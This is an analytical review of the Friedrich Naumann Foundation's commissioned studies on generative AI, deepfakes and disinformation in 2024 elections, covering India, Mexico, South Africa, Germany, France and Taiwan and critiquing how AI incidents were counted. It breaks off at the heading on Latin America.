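# The Friedrich Naumann Foundation for Freedom on AI, disinformation and deepfakes in elections

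## The foundation and its first report on generative AI in politics

The Friedrich Naumann Foundation for Freedom is a German political foundation based in Potsdam. Theodor Heuss, the first president of West Germany, founded it in 1958 to offer political education on liberal principles. Each of Germany's larger parties has an affiliated foundation that relies mostly on public funding, runs seminars, awards scholarships and works with partners abroad. The Naumann Foundation is affiliated with the Free Democratic Party (FDP), the country's main liberal party. Since early 2024 the foundation has published a series of studies, most of them by outside authors, on how political actors use artificial intelligence around elections.

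The foundation acknowledges close ties to the FDP on its *About Us* page. The former finance minister Christian Lindner, an FDP politician, was one of its trustees in 2024, according to its annual report, the *Jahresbericht 2024* (2025). According to the same report, the foundation planned for an income of 93 million euros that year, including 90.7 million euros from the federal government and 3,000 euros from donations.

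That income depends on how the FDP fares with voters. In *From Educational Organization to Campaign Platform*, the foundation announced that its quota of federal funding would fall from 12.01 to 8.4 per cent in January 2026. It attributed the cut to the party's poor result in the 2025 federal election and to the foundation close to the far-right Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) now receiving federal money too. The Naumann Foundation had to save about 25 million euros a year and decided to close several offices abroad. The party's own finances are also poor. In September 2026, ntv reported in *Für die FDP läuft es auch finanziell nicht gut* that the FDP had failed to enter several state parliaments as well as the Bundestag and wanted to raise its membership fees.

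The foundation works in some 60 countries, and its offices in Taipei, Mexico City, Johannesburg and New Delhi probably help explain which elections its studies cover. The network is shrinking, partly for lack of money, but the foundation blamed the Georgian government for the closure of its Tbilisi office on 30 September 2026 in its *Pressemitteilung zur Beendigung der Arbeit der Friedrich-Naumann-Stiftung für die Freiheit in Georgien* (2026).

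Election fakes pose a dilemma for a liberal foundation. A forged recording can cheat voters of an informed choice, which is a reason to take it down. But if the state decides what counts as forged, misleading or merely satirical, the government of the day gains a say over what its opponents may publish. Both worries appear in the foundation's annual report. Its managing director, Annett Witte, names disinformation among the pressures on liberal democracy, while its chairman, Karl-Heinz Paqué, describes a campaign that calls on people to act against censorship. The chair of the trustees, Ludwig Theodor Heuss, wants a state that protects people without patronising them. For an event called *The Future of Political Discourse*, the foundation asked how far freedom of opinion goes in a polarised climate. These positions don't settle what to do about a particular deepfake, and the authors whom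 the foundation commissions have had to decide that for themselves.

### The basic terms

Generative AI means systems, such as ChatGPT, that produce text, images, audio or video on request. Disinformation is false or misleading information that somebody spreads on purpose. In May 2023, for example, accounts on X (formerly Twitter) posed as news outlets and posted a picture, probably AI-made, of an explosion at the Pentagon. Misinformation is a wider term that does not require intent, so it also covers posts by people who shared the picture because they believed it.

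A deepfake is an image, recording or video that someone has made or altered with AI so that it appears to show something real, such as the March 2022 video in which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, seemed to declare surrender. A cheapfake, or shallowfake, relies on simple editing or false context and needs no generative AI. In 2019, for example, someone slowed down a recording of Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, which made her seem to slur her words. The liar's dividend is the advantage a politician gains by dismissing a genuine recording as an AI fake. For example, a minister recorded taking a bribe could claim that the voice was AI-generated.

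One remedy is a content restriction, which bans, removes or punishes particular content. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, for example, outlaws sharing intimate deepfakes without the subject's consent. Another is platform transparency, which requires social media companies to publish data about accounts, advertising, moderation and manipulation campaigns without restricting content. An example is a public archive showing who paid for each political advertisement. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets duties for online platforms and requires the largest ones to assess risks to elections. In the foundation's project with the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP), a think tank, an AI incident is one distinct case of AI use around an election that researchers found in news coverage, such as the cloning of a candidate's voice.

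### How the systems work

The foundation's series began with Christian Schwieter and Milan Gandhi's *Vilify, Ridicule, Disinform*. Both were fellows at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a London-based non-profit that studies extremism and disinformation. The foundation published the paper, dated February 2024, and ISD released it on its own site on 14 March. Reviewers from both organisations read it, but the views are Schwieter and Gandhi's.

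Schwieter and Gandhi start with text. A system such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, which learns statistical patterns from an enormous body of writing during training. Some of that writing was under copyright, which led to lawsuits against OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The model responds to a user's request by adding one plausible word after another until it has a sentence, a page or potentially a novel. Schwieter and Gandhi note that whether such models could plan or reason was in dispute at the time. The dispute hardly mattered for propaganda, because anybody could use the models to write in many languages and in almost any format.

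The paper describes an older technique for producing images, audio and video, the generative adversarial network. It consists of two neural networks, a generator that produces fakes and a discriminator that tries to tell them from real examples, and each improves by working against the other. This technique can produce lifelike portraits of people who do not exist. The description fits less well with the newer tools that the paper also names. Stable Diffusion, for example, uses diffusion, in which a network learns to turn random noise into a picture step by step. With either technique, a person at home could now do what had once taken patience and skill with Photoshop.

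The paper's account of the technology's limits is now out of date. By late 2026, language models do software work that would take a skilled person a day or more, and consumers can generate realistic video with matching speech from a typed prompt.

### Seventeen cases and three purposes

Schwieter and Gandhi sort the political uses of generative AI by purpose: campaigning, entertainment, and disinformation campaigns. Their appendix lists seventeen cases between March 2022 and October 2023. They took these from media reports, so the list cannot show how common such content was, and they call their own harm ratings a "crude heuristic". The appendix also includes informative details that they do not dwell on. They could name the tool in only four cases, the platform did nothing in ten, and they record only one removal.

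Most of the report's campaign examples come from Argentina's 2023 election. Sergio Massa's team gave supporters tools to make posters of him in the style of Soviet propaganda or *Ghostbusters*, and the campaign of his rival, Javier Milei, put Massa's face on a Chinese communist poster. The report presents this as a healthy way for supporters to take part. It expresses more concern about a deepfake, later deleted, in which Milei appeared to explain how to set up a market in human organs. In the United States, the Republican Party labelled its AI-made video of a dystopia under a re-elected Joe Biden, but Ron DeSantis's campaign did not label its AI images of Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, the government's leading adviser on Covid-19. Labelling did not always help. Amnesty International labelled its AI images of police violence in Colombia, which it used to protect protesters' identities,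 but withdrew them after critics said they damaged its credibility.

The only German politician in the collection is Norbert Kleinwächter of the AfD. In spring 2023 an unlabelled AI image of angry migrants appeared on his Instagram account with a slogan against taking in more refugees. He defended it as a cheap way around image rights and said that anyone could see it was an illustration. Schwieter and Gandhi warn that such a picture can feed hatred of a group even if nobody takes it for a photograph. In *The use of generative AI by the German Far Right* (2025), ISD researchers described the AfD as central to a broader far-right trend, with images and short videos that cast immigrants as a threat to blonde, blue-eyed Germans. They also cited a *Süddeutsche Zeitung* investigation which found that the party often works with an outside media agency to produce such material.

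AI images made as entertainment can deceive people when they are shared without their original captions. In March 2023 Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, posted AI images of Trump wrestling with police officers. His text made their origin clear, but the images carried no label, and other people shared them without the text. A picture of Vladimir Putin kneeling before Xi Jinping spread in the same way from pro-Ukrainian Telegram channels to X. The report also gives the example of the Russian pranksters Vovan and Lexus, who in 2022 tricked the mayors of Berlin, Madrid and Vienna into video calls with a fake mayor of Kyiv. The Berlin mayor's office alleged a deepfake, though nobody has established that the pair used AI.

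The evidence on organised disinformation is more mixed than the paper's title suggests. Microsoft reported in 2023 that AI images won suspected Chinese influence accounts more engagement than their earlier posts had received. But the Zelensky surrender video was crude and easy to spot, even though hackers had put a matching report on a Ukrainian news channel. Users of the commercial service Synthesia created fake newsreaders to praise the governments of Venezuela and China, but these seem to have found almost no audience. ISD itself had uncovered at least 64 accounts on X that attacked the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, apparently with text from ChatGPT. One of them revealed its use of the software by posting a refusal to write hate speech.

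The report describes audio fakes as more worrying. In Poland, the largest opposition party, Civic Platform, cloned the prime minister's voice to read out leaked emails in an advertisement and admitted it only after criticism. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a recording appeared in which the leader of Progressive Slovakia seemed to discuss buying votes with a journalist. Slovak law forbids active campaigning in the last 48 hours but exempts social media posts, so the fake could circulate while the parties had few ways to respond. In Britain, a clip of the Labour leader Keir Starmer apparently swearing at staff reached 1.6 million views, and experts consulted by the fact-checkers at Full Fact could not agree on how it was made.

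The Polish case also shows a weakness in the scheme. Civic Platform's advertisement was campaigning by any ordinary standard, yet it is classified as disinformation. The classification depends on intent, which outsiders can only infer.

### What the authors recommend

Schwieter and Gandhi's first piece of advice is to stop calling everything a deepfake. News outlets treated the slowed-down Pelosi video as a warning about deepfake technology. In 2023 *Fortune* wrote of a "deepfake-influenced" Turkish election after President Erdoğan showed a rally a spliced video linking his rival to Kurdish militants. Ordinary editing could have produced that video. Calling such videos deepfakes makes propagandists look more capable than they are and hides how much they can do with old methods. Schwieter and Gandhi found no conclusive evidence that AI had solved propagandists' usual problems, namely that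 few posts go viral and that political attitudes are hard to shift.

They also ask policymakers and platforms to take cloned voices as seriously as pictures. Many people know that images can be faked, but fewer suspect a voice. Meta's rules on manipulated media at the time covered only video. They also fear that sexual deepfakes will keep women from running for office. The paper cites an estimate that up to 95 per cent of deepfakes online were intimate images made without consent, nearly all of women.

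The report is cautious about technical remedies. Detection software built on neural networks identifies fakes better than human reviewers do, but those who make fakes can train against it, compression by social media platforms weakens it, and it is usually used only after a fake has spread. Labelling depends on detection and on the platforms. In June 2023 the European Commission urged signatories of its voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation to label AI content. X had already left the code, although following it helps a company show that it complies with the DSA. The report leaves open whether people would trust a label written by a social media company, and how anyone would police labels on WhatsApp.

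Provenance takes the opposite approach and certifies what is genuine. Under the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose members include Microsoft, Adobe and the BBC, a camera or editing program attaches a sealed record of a file's origin and every later edit. The seal relies on a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that no longer matches if anyone tampers with it. Schwieter and Gandhi point out that a video of a human rights abuse filmed on an old phone will have no seal. The abuser can then use the missing seal to cast doubt on the video, an example of the liar's dividend.

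The report could draw only on a leaked draft of the EU's AI Act, which would require people who use AI to make lifelike images, audio or video of existing persons, places or events to disclose this. It says a ban on generative AI in campaigns will become difficult, if not impossible, and suggests that updated campaign laws could punish parties, politicians and campaign staff who fail to label such material. A labelling rule fits the foundation's premises rather well, since it leaves satire legal and requires only disclosure. It would have applied to DeSantis and Civic Platform, but it would do nothing about an anonymous account in the last two days before a vote, where the report's own evidence looks most worrying.

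### Trust, and the foundation's optimism

The paper ends with a discussion of trust. In 2023, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier had argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown, and that the deeper problem was people who reject credible sources. Schwieter and Gandhi reply that the threat could still be real even though it was unproven that AI makes propaganda more persuasive, but they agree that demand for misinformation matters. People judge truth largely by cues such as whether they have met a claim before, so repetition makes claims more believable, and they listen to sources that seem to share their values. Schwieter and Gandhi therefore conclude that fewer fakes or more good journalism will not be enough, and that any strategy must rebuild trust in government, the press, civil society and universities.

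The sceptical view has since gained support. *Don't Panic Yet*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute in New York, reviews the 2024 elections and concludes that the impact of generative AI on them has been overblown, partly because mass persuasion and reaching target audiences are both difficult.

The argument about trust has thin support in places. As evidence of low trust in Western Europe, the report cites a press release by the PR firm Edelman from January 2014, long before ChatGPT. If anything, this supports the case that distrust has causes other than AI, but it is weak evidence about Europe in 2024. The report also leaves open how a government would win trust back.

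In *Democracy and AI* (2024), an article published on 27 May, the foundation cited a survey in which 69 per cent of the German population thought the state was overstretched. It argued that citizens would trust a state that worked better, and that AI could help bring this about. The article introduced a report written for the foundation by Nikolai Horn and Matthieu Binder of the Berlin think tank iRights.Lab, which gives some 30 examples of how AI can support democracy. In Ukraine, the application Dozorro searches public tenders for signs of corruption. German municipalities use a sign-language avatar to make information accessible, and the European Parliament wants software to find and summarise documents for its members. The foundation's deputy chair, the former justice minister Sabine Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger, presented the report with Horn at re:publica, a large digital festival in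 Berlin, on a panel that was also due to discuss possible objections.

This optimism contradicts Schwieter and Gandhi less than it might seem to, because much of it concerns AI that isn't generative. Dozorro recognises patterns and doesn't generate content, and one thesis in *Democracy and AI* is that people should look beyond generative systems. Another is that AI can serve democracy only where democratic structures already function. The article explains what the systems are for but gives no figures on what they have achieved.

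The report proposes judging each use of AI by whether it expands or diminishes people's authorship of their own actions. The foundation draws this test from the German Ethics Council and calls it the liberal view of humanity. Software that flags suspicious tenders for investigators passes easily. A cloned voice that makes a candidate appear to say things they never said fails, and a filter that decides for voters what they may hear might fail too.

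## Counting AI incidents in the 2024 elections

Schwieter and Gandhi had collected seventeen cases from media reports, but these reports could not show how common such cases were. The foundation tried to count them in its next project, the AI/Democracy Initiative. It worked with the DGAP on 2024 elections in India, Mexico, South Africa, France, the United States and Germany. The German part covered the European election and the state elections in Saxony, Thuringia and Brandenburg. The DGAP wanted to have recommendations ready for the 2025 German federal election.

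The Friedrich Naumann Foundation covered India, Mexico and South Africa, and its partner, the DGAP, covered the other countries, according to the foundation's *AI in the super election year*. In November 2024 the foundation published a paper on each of its three countries, all by outside authors. Katja Muñoz of the DGAP and Emma Laumann, a master's student, helped to edit all three. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, the foundation close to the Christian Democrats (CDU), published Muñoz and Laumann's own study of Germany, *KI und Wahlen*.

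### From news articles to incidents

Parties have little reason to reveal that they use AI, and platforms do not label AI content reliably. The researchers therefore searched news coverage with Cision, a commercial media monitoring tool. They wrote a separate query for each country, adapted to its language, parties and candidates.

Muñoz and Laumann print the German query in full. It matched articles whose headline contained a term such as "KI" (the German abbreviation for AI), "deepfake" or "bots", and whose text mentioned both politics, a party or a leading politician and social media or a particular platform. The query would have missed a local report about an AI-made poster on a lamp post if the report didn't mention a social network.

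The researchers then went through the results by hand, picked out specific cases and removed duplicates, so that an event with twenty headlines counted once. They sorted the cases by type of threat, using five categories from the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, which uses them to analyse foreign manipulation campaigns. These cover attacks on the information people consume, their ability to vote, candidates and parties, trust in democracy, and election infrastructure. The DGAP added a sixth category for uses of AI that had political implications but fitted none of the five. Local partners sorted the cases for India, Mexico and South Africa, and the DGAP sorted the others.

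| Country | Period in 2024 | Articles | Cases | Articles per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 1 January to 30 June | 5,934 | 48 | 124 |
| Germany | 1 January to 23 September | 4,140 | 37 | 112 |
| India | 1 January to 30 June | 1,536 | 62 | 25 |
| France | 1 January to 12 July | 482 | 14 | 34 |
| South Africa | 1 January to 30 June | 261 | 12 | 22 |

The DGAP reports that the United States had the most articles and incidents, but its description of the method gives neither number. If the ranking is right, the American totals must exceed 5,934 articles and 62 incidents.

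The ratio in the last column mostly reflects how much coverage the researchers had to sift, so it is a poor measure of how much AI each campaign contained. DGAP's *South Africa* has the most cases relative to articles, one for every 22, compared with one for every 124 in DGAP's *Mexico*, yet the South African researchers found hardly any AI in their election. The number of articles depends on the size of a country's press, how many outlets carry the same story, the breadth of the query and how much journalists are writing about AI. A wave of opinion pieces about ChatGPT, for example, adds hundreds of articles and no cases.

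The number of cases is a better guide, but it relies on news reports, and journalists notice public posts. A cloned voice that relatives forward to each other on WhatsApp goes uncounted unless somebody passes it to a newsroom or a fact-checker. The DGAP acknowledges this gap and concedes that researchers have no way to study what circulates privately on WhatsApp, which 84 per cent of people in South Africa use. It defends the method by saying that the incidents in the news are arguably the most influential. That may be true of a fake aimed at a national leader, but it is less convincing for a rumour about a mayor.

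The German count also depends heavily on judgement. Muñoz and Laumann filed 14 of their 37 cases under attacks on candidates and parties, 11 under information consumption and 12 in the sixth category. That last group includes an AI-made song that reached the German charts and a deepfake of the television doctor Eckart von Hirschhausen in a scam involving slimming pills, neither of which has much to do with an election. The attacks on candidates include an AI-generated person that the CDU in Saxony used to promote itself, and a video of Chancellor Olaf Scholz as a bodybuilder, which the study elsewhere uses to illustrate deepfakes without direct political influence. Two entries about two weeks apart both concern the German PR council's criticism of AI images from the AfD in Göppingen, so the researchers may have counted one affair twice.

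### Mexico

*Generative AI and Its Influence on Mexico's 2024 Elections*, by Del Pozo and Rojas Arroyo (2024) of the Eon Institute, a Mexican think tank, combines the DGAP's search with the views of 13 experts. It reports 44 cases between January and July, while the DGAP reports 48 between January and June from the same 5,934 articles. The longer period should produce more cases, and neither publication explains the difference.

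Their classification is the most detailed in the project. Their table sets the five threats against five aims a manipulator might have: to dismiss criticism, distort a story, distract attention, dismay opponents or divide communities. One case can have several aims or targets, so the 44 cases received 52 marks. Of these, 27 were for attacks on candidates and parties, 16 for information consumption, six for trust in democracy and three for the ability to vote. Election infrastructure received none, and the table has no column for the DGAP's sixth category.

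The 27 marks for attacks on candidates and parties may represent fewer than 27 cases, because a case can have more than one mark. If each of the 44 cases received at least one mark, only eight of the 52 marks can be additional marks for a case that already had one. Attacks on candidates and parties therefore make up between 19 and 27 of the 44 cases, or 43 to 61 per cent.

Del Pozo and Rojas Arroyo found little malicious use of generative AI, and many of the supposed deepfakes turned out to be cheapfakes. A news search can therefore overcount AI incidents as well as undercount them. It also picks up accusations that something was made with AI. The paper's list of deepfakes includes a recording in which the head of the state comptroller's office in Michoacán seemed to press people to vote for the ruling party, Morena. She blamed AI, but the paper mentions no test of the recording. If it was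 genuine, the case is an example of the liar's dividend rather than a deepfake.

The paper identifies at least two cases of the liar's dividend. In one, a recording seemed to capture a mayor, Paola Angón, discussing paying to be considered for re-election. She dismissed it as a deepfake, but detection software rated it 95 per cent authentic. This score is evidence that the recording is real, but not proof, because detectors can be unreliable. In the other case, former president Vicente Fox blamed AI for the spelling mistakes in his tweets.

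Several of the cases were ordinary fraud, in which criminals used famous politicians to attract victims during a campaign. In January 2024 a deepfake showed Claudia Sheinbaum, who went on to win the presidency, inviting people to invest in a fake financial platform. Other fraudsters used the face of the outgoing president, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, to sell land or shares in the state oil company.

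The authors found at least two attacks on women candidates that used AI-made intimate images, one on a candidate for mayor of Monterrey and one on a candidate in the state of Tamaulipas. They also describe the use of AI to "beautify" pictures of women candidates to appeal to voters. They do not class this as violence, but they think it reinforces the standards people use to attack women in politics.

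Why was there so little? The authors and their experts give three reasons:

- The presidential race was not close. Sheinbaum won 59.4 per cent of the vote and her nearest rival 27.9 per cent, so neither side had much to gain from aggressive new methods.
- Many voters lacked good internet access, and campaigns returned to traditional methods after the pandemic.
- Campaign teams were short of money and technical skill.

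The first reason is more convincing for the presidency than for the rest of the ballot. Mexicans filled 20,708 posts that day, 20,079 of them local, and many of the listed fakes concerned mayors, local candidates and state officials. The other two reasons are plausible but rest on the experts' impressions.

### India

India had the most cases of the five countries with published totals, and its parties used AI openly. Dhanuraj, Harilal and Solomon (2024), in *Generative AI and Its Influence on India's 2024 Elections*, cite an estimate that 50 million dollars went on AI-generated campaign material, about 0.3 per cent of the 16 billion dollars they give for total election spending. The paper draws on published sources and interviews with analysts, lawyers, journalists and AI companies.

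Much of the money went on AI-generated voices and faces. Two rival parties in Tamil Nadu used AI to recreate dead leaders, one in a video and the other with a cloned voice. Workers for the Aam Aadmi Party released messages in the voice of their jailed leader, Arvind Kejriwal, and labelled them as AI. Prime Minister Narendra Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) used AI to translate his Hindi speeches into regional languages. The deceptive examples include unlabelled deepfakes of the actors Ranveer Singh and Aamir Khan criticising Modi, and a cloned news anchor predicting a candidate's victory beside an invented exit poll.

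The classification is poorly suited to this mixture. Dhanuraj and colleagues classify both Kejriwal's labelled messages and an AI presenter's Holi greeting to voters as threats to information consumption. The scheme was designed to analyse foreign manipulation, and the only place in it for a party's honest use of AI is the sixth category. India's 62 cases therefore include some that were not deceptive.

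The paper's most interesting claim is that AI helps small parties. An average constituency has about 1.5 million voters, and rallies are expensive. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who makes deepfakes commercially, said a two-day event with the Congress politician Rahul Gandhi cost about 1.2 million dollars in 2018. He said a party can now send half a million personalised calls and messages in a politician's voice for less than 60,000 dollars. Jadoun sells such services, so he has an interest in the comparison. Naveen Kumar, an experienced analyst, said AI is no substitute for a candidate who comes to the door and asks for votes with folded hands.

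The paper's examples only partly support the claim. A member of the BJP in Rajasthan spent $24,000 on AI calls and video messages to reach 1.2 million people, or two cents per person. But the BJP accounted for 55 per cent of declared party spending between 2014 and 2023. Cheap tools help a poor party reach voters it could not otherwise afford to reach, but a rich party can buy them too and usually has better data on whom to call.

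Jadoun also said he received about 200 requests, a significant proportion of them from politicians who wanted a rival's face put on sexually explicit material. One client wanted a deliberately poor fake of his own party's candidate, so that the party could dismiss any damaging real video that appeared later. Jadoun refused. That request amounts to a planned liar's dividend, and a news search would not have found it.

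Most false content in the campaign was less sophisticated. Dhanuraj and colleagues report that Project Shakti, a fact-checking initiative backed by Google, found that AI had generated only 2 per cent of the content. The rest relied on simple editing or on real pictures and news out of context. The figure covers only what reached the fact-checkers, so it misses some of the same things a news search does. But unlike the DGAP's counts, it has a denominator, so it gives some indication of proportions. The low figure fits poorly with the paper's conclusion, whose heading refers to AI's growing threat to future elections.

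### South Africa

In *Generative AI and Its Influence on South Africa's 2024 Elections*, Van Damme, Findlay and Cornelissen (2024) tried to do more than count incidents. They used three indirect measures, or proxy indicators: the spread of AI-generated disinformation, the extent of foreign manipulation, and changes in trust in government and the media. They found few AI fakes, little direct evidence of large-scale foreign interference, and no marked fall in trust in the media that they could connect with AI. Fact-checkers at Africa Check also saw far less AI-generated false information than they had expected.

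The last of these indicators, trust in the news, is the weakest because scandals, the economy and the behaviour of the press all affect it. Trust rose from 49 per cent in 2019 to 61 per cent in 2022 and fell to 57 per cent in 2024, still well above the global average of 40 per cent, but we cannot tell from these figures whether AI did damage.

Van Damme and colleagues suggest that public awareness helped to protect South Africa. They cite an Ipsos survey in which 77 per cent of South Africans agreed that AI makes it easier to produce realistic fake news, compared with 74 per cent worldwide, and 52 per cent thought AI will make disinformation worse, compared with 51 per cent worldwide. Such small differences can hardly explain why the election had so few deepfakes. The DGAP points to cost and limited access to the technology, which seems a more likely explanation.

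The paper presents people's actions as a greater concern than AI. Parties and other clients hired "mega influencers", anonymous accounts with large followings on X, to praise one side and attack another, and some of these accounts later changed sides. Three days before the vote, members of former president Jacob Zuma's MK Party stormed storage sites of the electoral commission. They posted pictures of blank ballot boxes and implied that someone was stealing votes. None of this needed AI, which matches the argument in *Don't Panic Yet* that a focus on AI distracts from more basic threats, such as attacks on the integrity of elections.

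### Germany

In Germany, the researchers found that official campaigns used a lot of AI, especially the AfD's. Muñoz and Laumann write that the party used AI images, graphics and videos to stir up emotion about subjects such as migration, give its politicians a uniform look and save money on photographs. It rarely labelled them, though many were obviously artificial, including a campaign video from the AfD in Brandenburg that showed a threatening future and simple solutions. The SPD, CDU, FDP and Left Party used AI material less and usually labelled it.

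Parties also used AI in less dramatic ways. The AfD and the FDP in Saxony offered chatbots that answered questions about their programmes. The Sahra Wagenknecht Alliance, a new party with few staff, used ChatGPT to sort large amounts of text. Its Instagram videos had an AI voice singing the party's name over a dance beat.

Muñoz and Laumann conclude that German parties used AI mainly to strengthen their own message rather than to discredit opponents. Their count seems to contradict this, since attacks on candidates and parties form the largest category. The doubtful classifications explain part of the discrepancy. The rest probably comes from the method, because the press reports a fake of the chancellor but not every AfD picture of a blond family. The conclusion about the AfD is based on other material, including fact-checks and research on advertising, and is more convincing than the count.

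Their claim that the AfD's 15.9 per cent in the European election reflected the success of its digital strategy is much weaker, because they give no estimate of how the party would have done without that strategy.

### Counting in other ways

France offers the clearest test of how much a news search misses. DGAP's *France* lists 14 cases from more than six months of coverage. The non-profit AI Forensics instead searched the parties' own social media pages. It examined 31 parties between 1 May and 28 June, checked suspicious pictures with AI-image detection tools, and found 51 AI-generated images, which it called a conservative estimate (Euronews, 2024). The far-right National Rally, Reconquête and Les Patriotes were the most prominent users. AI Forensics' *Artificial Elections* followed work with the University of Amsterdam that had found such images in the National Rally's official European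 campaign.

The two totals measure different things, since one news story can cover dozens of pictures. The German list has one entry, dated 4 July 2024, about reports that far-right parties including the National Rally were using AI. Those reports are very probably about this same research, so the 51 French images seem to have been counted as one incident. The contrast suggests that news searches are poor at finding parties' routine use of AI, which was also the main German finding.

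Counts of AI incidents may work better for fakes that spread widely. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, followed the British, French and European elections in June and July 2024. According to the IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024), the institute counted only confirmed deepfakes and AI disinformation that had gone viral, and found 16 in the British campaign. This stricter definition gives a smaller number, but it excludes cases involving chart songs and slimming pills.

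In the United States, the Abundance Institute, a policy organisation, ran a tracker similar to the DGAP's, using articles from American websites and newspapers. The institute's *Part V* explains that each article had to contain terms for deception, AI and the election. The German query did not require a term for deception, so it could find harmless uses of AI that the American one was likely to miss. The two projects' totals would therefore not be comparable even if they covered the same country.

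Fact-checkers found a pattern in the United States similar to the one in India. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* describes some AI images and videos among the falsehoods of the American campaign, but its main example is Donald Trump's repeated claim that immigrants were being brought in to vote, which he could spread in speeches and interviews without AI. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections, we're still working* cautions that nobody has comprehensive data on the American election, so the extent of AI's influence remains unclear.

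The foundation concludes from the project that AI was "a new head of the Hydra" rather than a revolution, and that it did not directly influence the election results. The evidence supports the first claim fairly well. A search of news articles cannot establish the second, because it records what journalists noticed, not how people voted. The foundation also illustrates the danger of AI-powered disinformation with false rumours about disaster relief after Hurricanes Helene and Milton in the United States, but one of its examples, Elon Musk's claim that the authorities were blocking aid, did not involve a deepfake.

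The project was meant to prepare Germany for the federal election. Before that campaign was fully under way, the Social Democratic member of parliament Bengt Bergt shared an AI-generated video of the CDU's candidate, Friedrich Merz. In the 2024 state elections, the AfD had used such material freely, while the established parties held back. ISD's 2025 research on the German far right suggests that the AfD kept using it, but Bergt's video showed that the other parties could not be relied on to hold back.

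## Taiwan and Latin America: what the fakes did to voters

The foundation's Global Innovation Hub in Taipei invited Austin Horng-En Wang, a political scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, and the RAND Corporation, to study Taiwan's presidential election of 13 January 2024. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the 2024 Taiwan Presidential Election* (Wang 2025) follows one smear from its release to its effect on public opinion, which comes closer than a count of AI incidents to showing whether any of them changed a voter's mind.

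The target was Lai Ching-te, the candidate of the governing Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which Beijing regards as separatist. His opponents came from the Kuomintang (KMT) and the Taiwan People's Party (TPP), both more open to talks with China.

### The video of Lai Ching-te

At the start of January 2024 Lai's campaign released a video called *On the Road*. On 9 January, four days before the vote, accounts on X, Facebook and TikTok all posted an altered version at the same time. Somebody had synthesised Lai's voice and lip movements, so that he seemed to admit to an illegitimate child and to worry that a sex scandal might come out. (The foundation's web summary dates this to 2025 and puts it two weeks before the vote, both by mistake.)

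Hundreds of personal accounts and groups on Facebook then shared the video. Similar videos appeared on the messaging app Line, where users reported them to CoFacts, a service whose volunteers check suspicious messages that people forward to its chatbot. CoFacts keeps the messages in a public database, so researchers in Taiwan can see some private messages of the kind that the DGAP could not see on WhatsApp.

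Many of the Facebook accounts had profile pictures made with image generators or face-swapping software, and they were linked to groups that spread pro-China messages. Wang argues that such pictures save money and help accounts escape scrutiny and pass as local people. A suspicious user also can't trace an invented face to an original photo. Li's *Seeing is not believing (part II)*, an analysis for the Taiwan FactCheck Center, traced AI videos about Lai's supposed mistresses through 101 accounts and found that the older method of copying real people's profile pictures was still in use.

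Wang also found more than 20 new YouTube channels on which virtual presenters with AI voices read out Chinese state media articles attacking DPP politicians. Puma Shen, a DPP legislator who studies Chinese influence operations, says in The Cipher Brief's *China's Disinformation Offensive in Taiwan* that people then shared the videos on Facebook. The videos could bring the articles to Taiwanese people, few of whom would have read them on a state news site.

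Wang's evidence that China was involved is circumstantial. The altered video contained many simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China but not in Taiwan, and the channels that spread it also shared Chinese state media content. A CoFacts contributor who signs as E cites stronger support, an April 2024 Microsoft report that listed the illegitimate child story among AI-generated material China had used to interfere in the election.

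Wang traces the first AI video of this kind to November 2023, before *On the Road* came out, so the January fake was probably a new version of an older smear. The rumour did not need AI. The Strategist's *As Taiwan voted, Beijing spammed AI avatars* also describes faked paternity tests. The accounts it examined, which were linked to the Chinese propaganda network Spamouflage, most often pushed a different story, that Lai and his running mate had secretly signed a US$65 billion American arms deal. Li writes in *Seeing is not believing* that a month before the vote, most audiovisual disinformation in Taiwan still consisted of photoshopped pictures and old videos in a false context.

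### What Wang could measure

Wang used search interest to see whether people noticed the fake, and opinion data to see whether it changed what they thought of Lai. After 9 January, interest in the rumour jumped, while attention to the candidates' policies and to polling fell. Opinion of Lai across the electorate did not change significantly, but his opponents' supporters rated him lower than before.

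The jump in searches is the more solid result because it followed a coordinated release and has no obvious alternative explanation. But it shows curiosity, and people who search for a rumour may be trying to check it. The drop in attention to polls may have had nothing to do with the video. Ho (2024) reported in *Taiwan elections* that Taiwan's blackout on opinion polls began on 3 January, so there were no new polls to look up.

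The lower ratings are harder to interpret. Wang compares opinion before and after a date, without comparing similar voters whom the video could not have reached, so anything else that happened in the last days of the campaign could have lowered the ratings. On 9 January itself, the government sent an alert to phones across Taiwan about a Chinese satellite launch, and the English text wrongly called the satellite a missile. Opposition politicians criticised the alert, which gave their supporters another reason to dislike the governing party's candidate. Partisans' views also tend to harden as a vote approaches. Chance is also a more plausible explanation when a change appears in one group but not in the whole electorate.

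Even if the video caused the drop, it probably lost Lai few votes, since the people who thought less of him already preferred somebody else. That fits with *US-skepticism and transnational conspiracy in the 2024 Taiwanese presidential election*, a peer-reviewed study that Wang co-wrote, which found most misinformation in China-friendly political groups. The foundation says in its summary that the fakes polarised voters. They may have, but a before-and-after comparison is weak evidence for such a firm statement.

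The result doesn't suggest that Lai's support collapsed either. He led the KMT by 33 per cent to 30 in a TVBS poll on 1 January and won by 40 per cent to 33. The poll included undecided voters, and twelve days of campaigning followed it, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of one video. But The Strategist also judged that the impact on the outcome was probably minimal.

Later fakes may be harder to study in this way. In TaiwanPlus' *The Impact of AI-Generated Influence Operations on Taiwan's Democracy*, Summer Chen of the fact-checking group FactLink describes AI clips that spread during Taiwan's 2025 recall elections. The clips last a few seconds and have no text or story, only a strong emotion. Unlike a rumour about an illegitimate child, they give people nothing to search for and fact-checkers nothing to refute.

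### Latin America

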